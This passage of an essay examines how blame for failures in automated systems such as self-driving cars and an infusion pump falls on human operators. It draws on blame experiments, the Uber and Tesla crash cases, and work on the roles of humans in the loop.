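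Experiments partly support her. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in cars with shared control. When the human and the machine both made an error, people blamed the machine less. When only one erred, they blamed that one more, whether human or machine. This suggests that a nurse who did nothing wrong might escape blame, but that even a small mistake by the nurse could draw attention away from a serious fault in the pump.

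One reply to Elish is that operators sometimes deserve the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The car's sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, so an attentive driver would probably have had time to brake. But Uber was still at fault, because it had asked the driver to spend hours watching a machine that rarely failed, which people do badly.

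Courts can divide responsibility in such cases. In 2025 a Florida jury considered a fatal crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had bent down to look for a dropped phone. The jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla, and awarded about $243 million against the company. Elish's critics can fairly cite this as evidence that the human doesn't always take all the blame. However, a lawsuit can take years, and a nurse may face an internal investigation or lose their job long before a court examines the pump's design.

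Another reply is that somebody has to be accountable, and a named clinician gives the patient a person to hold responsible. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list accountability and correcting the machine's errors among several roles that a person in an automated system may have. They want lawmakers to decide which role the person is meant to have and then provide what that role requires. A nurse who is there to correct errors needs enough time and information to do so. If the nurse's only role is to take the blame, the arrangement doesn't make the patient safer, and it weakens the manufacturer's incentive to improve the pump.
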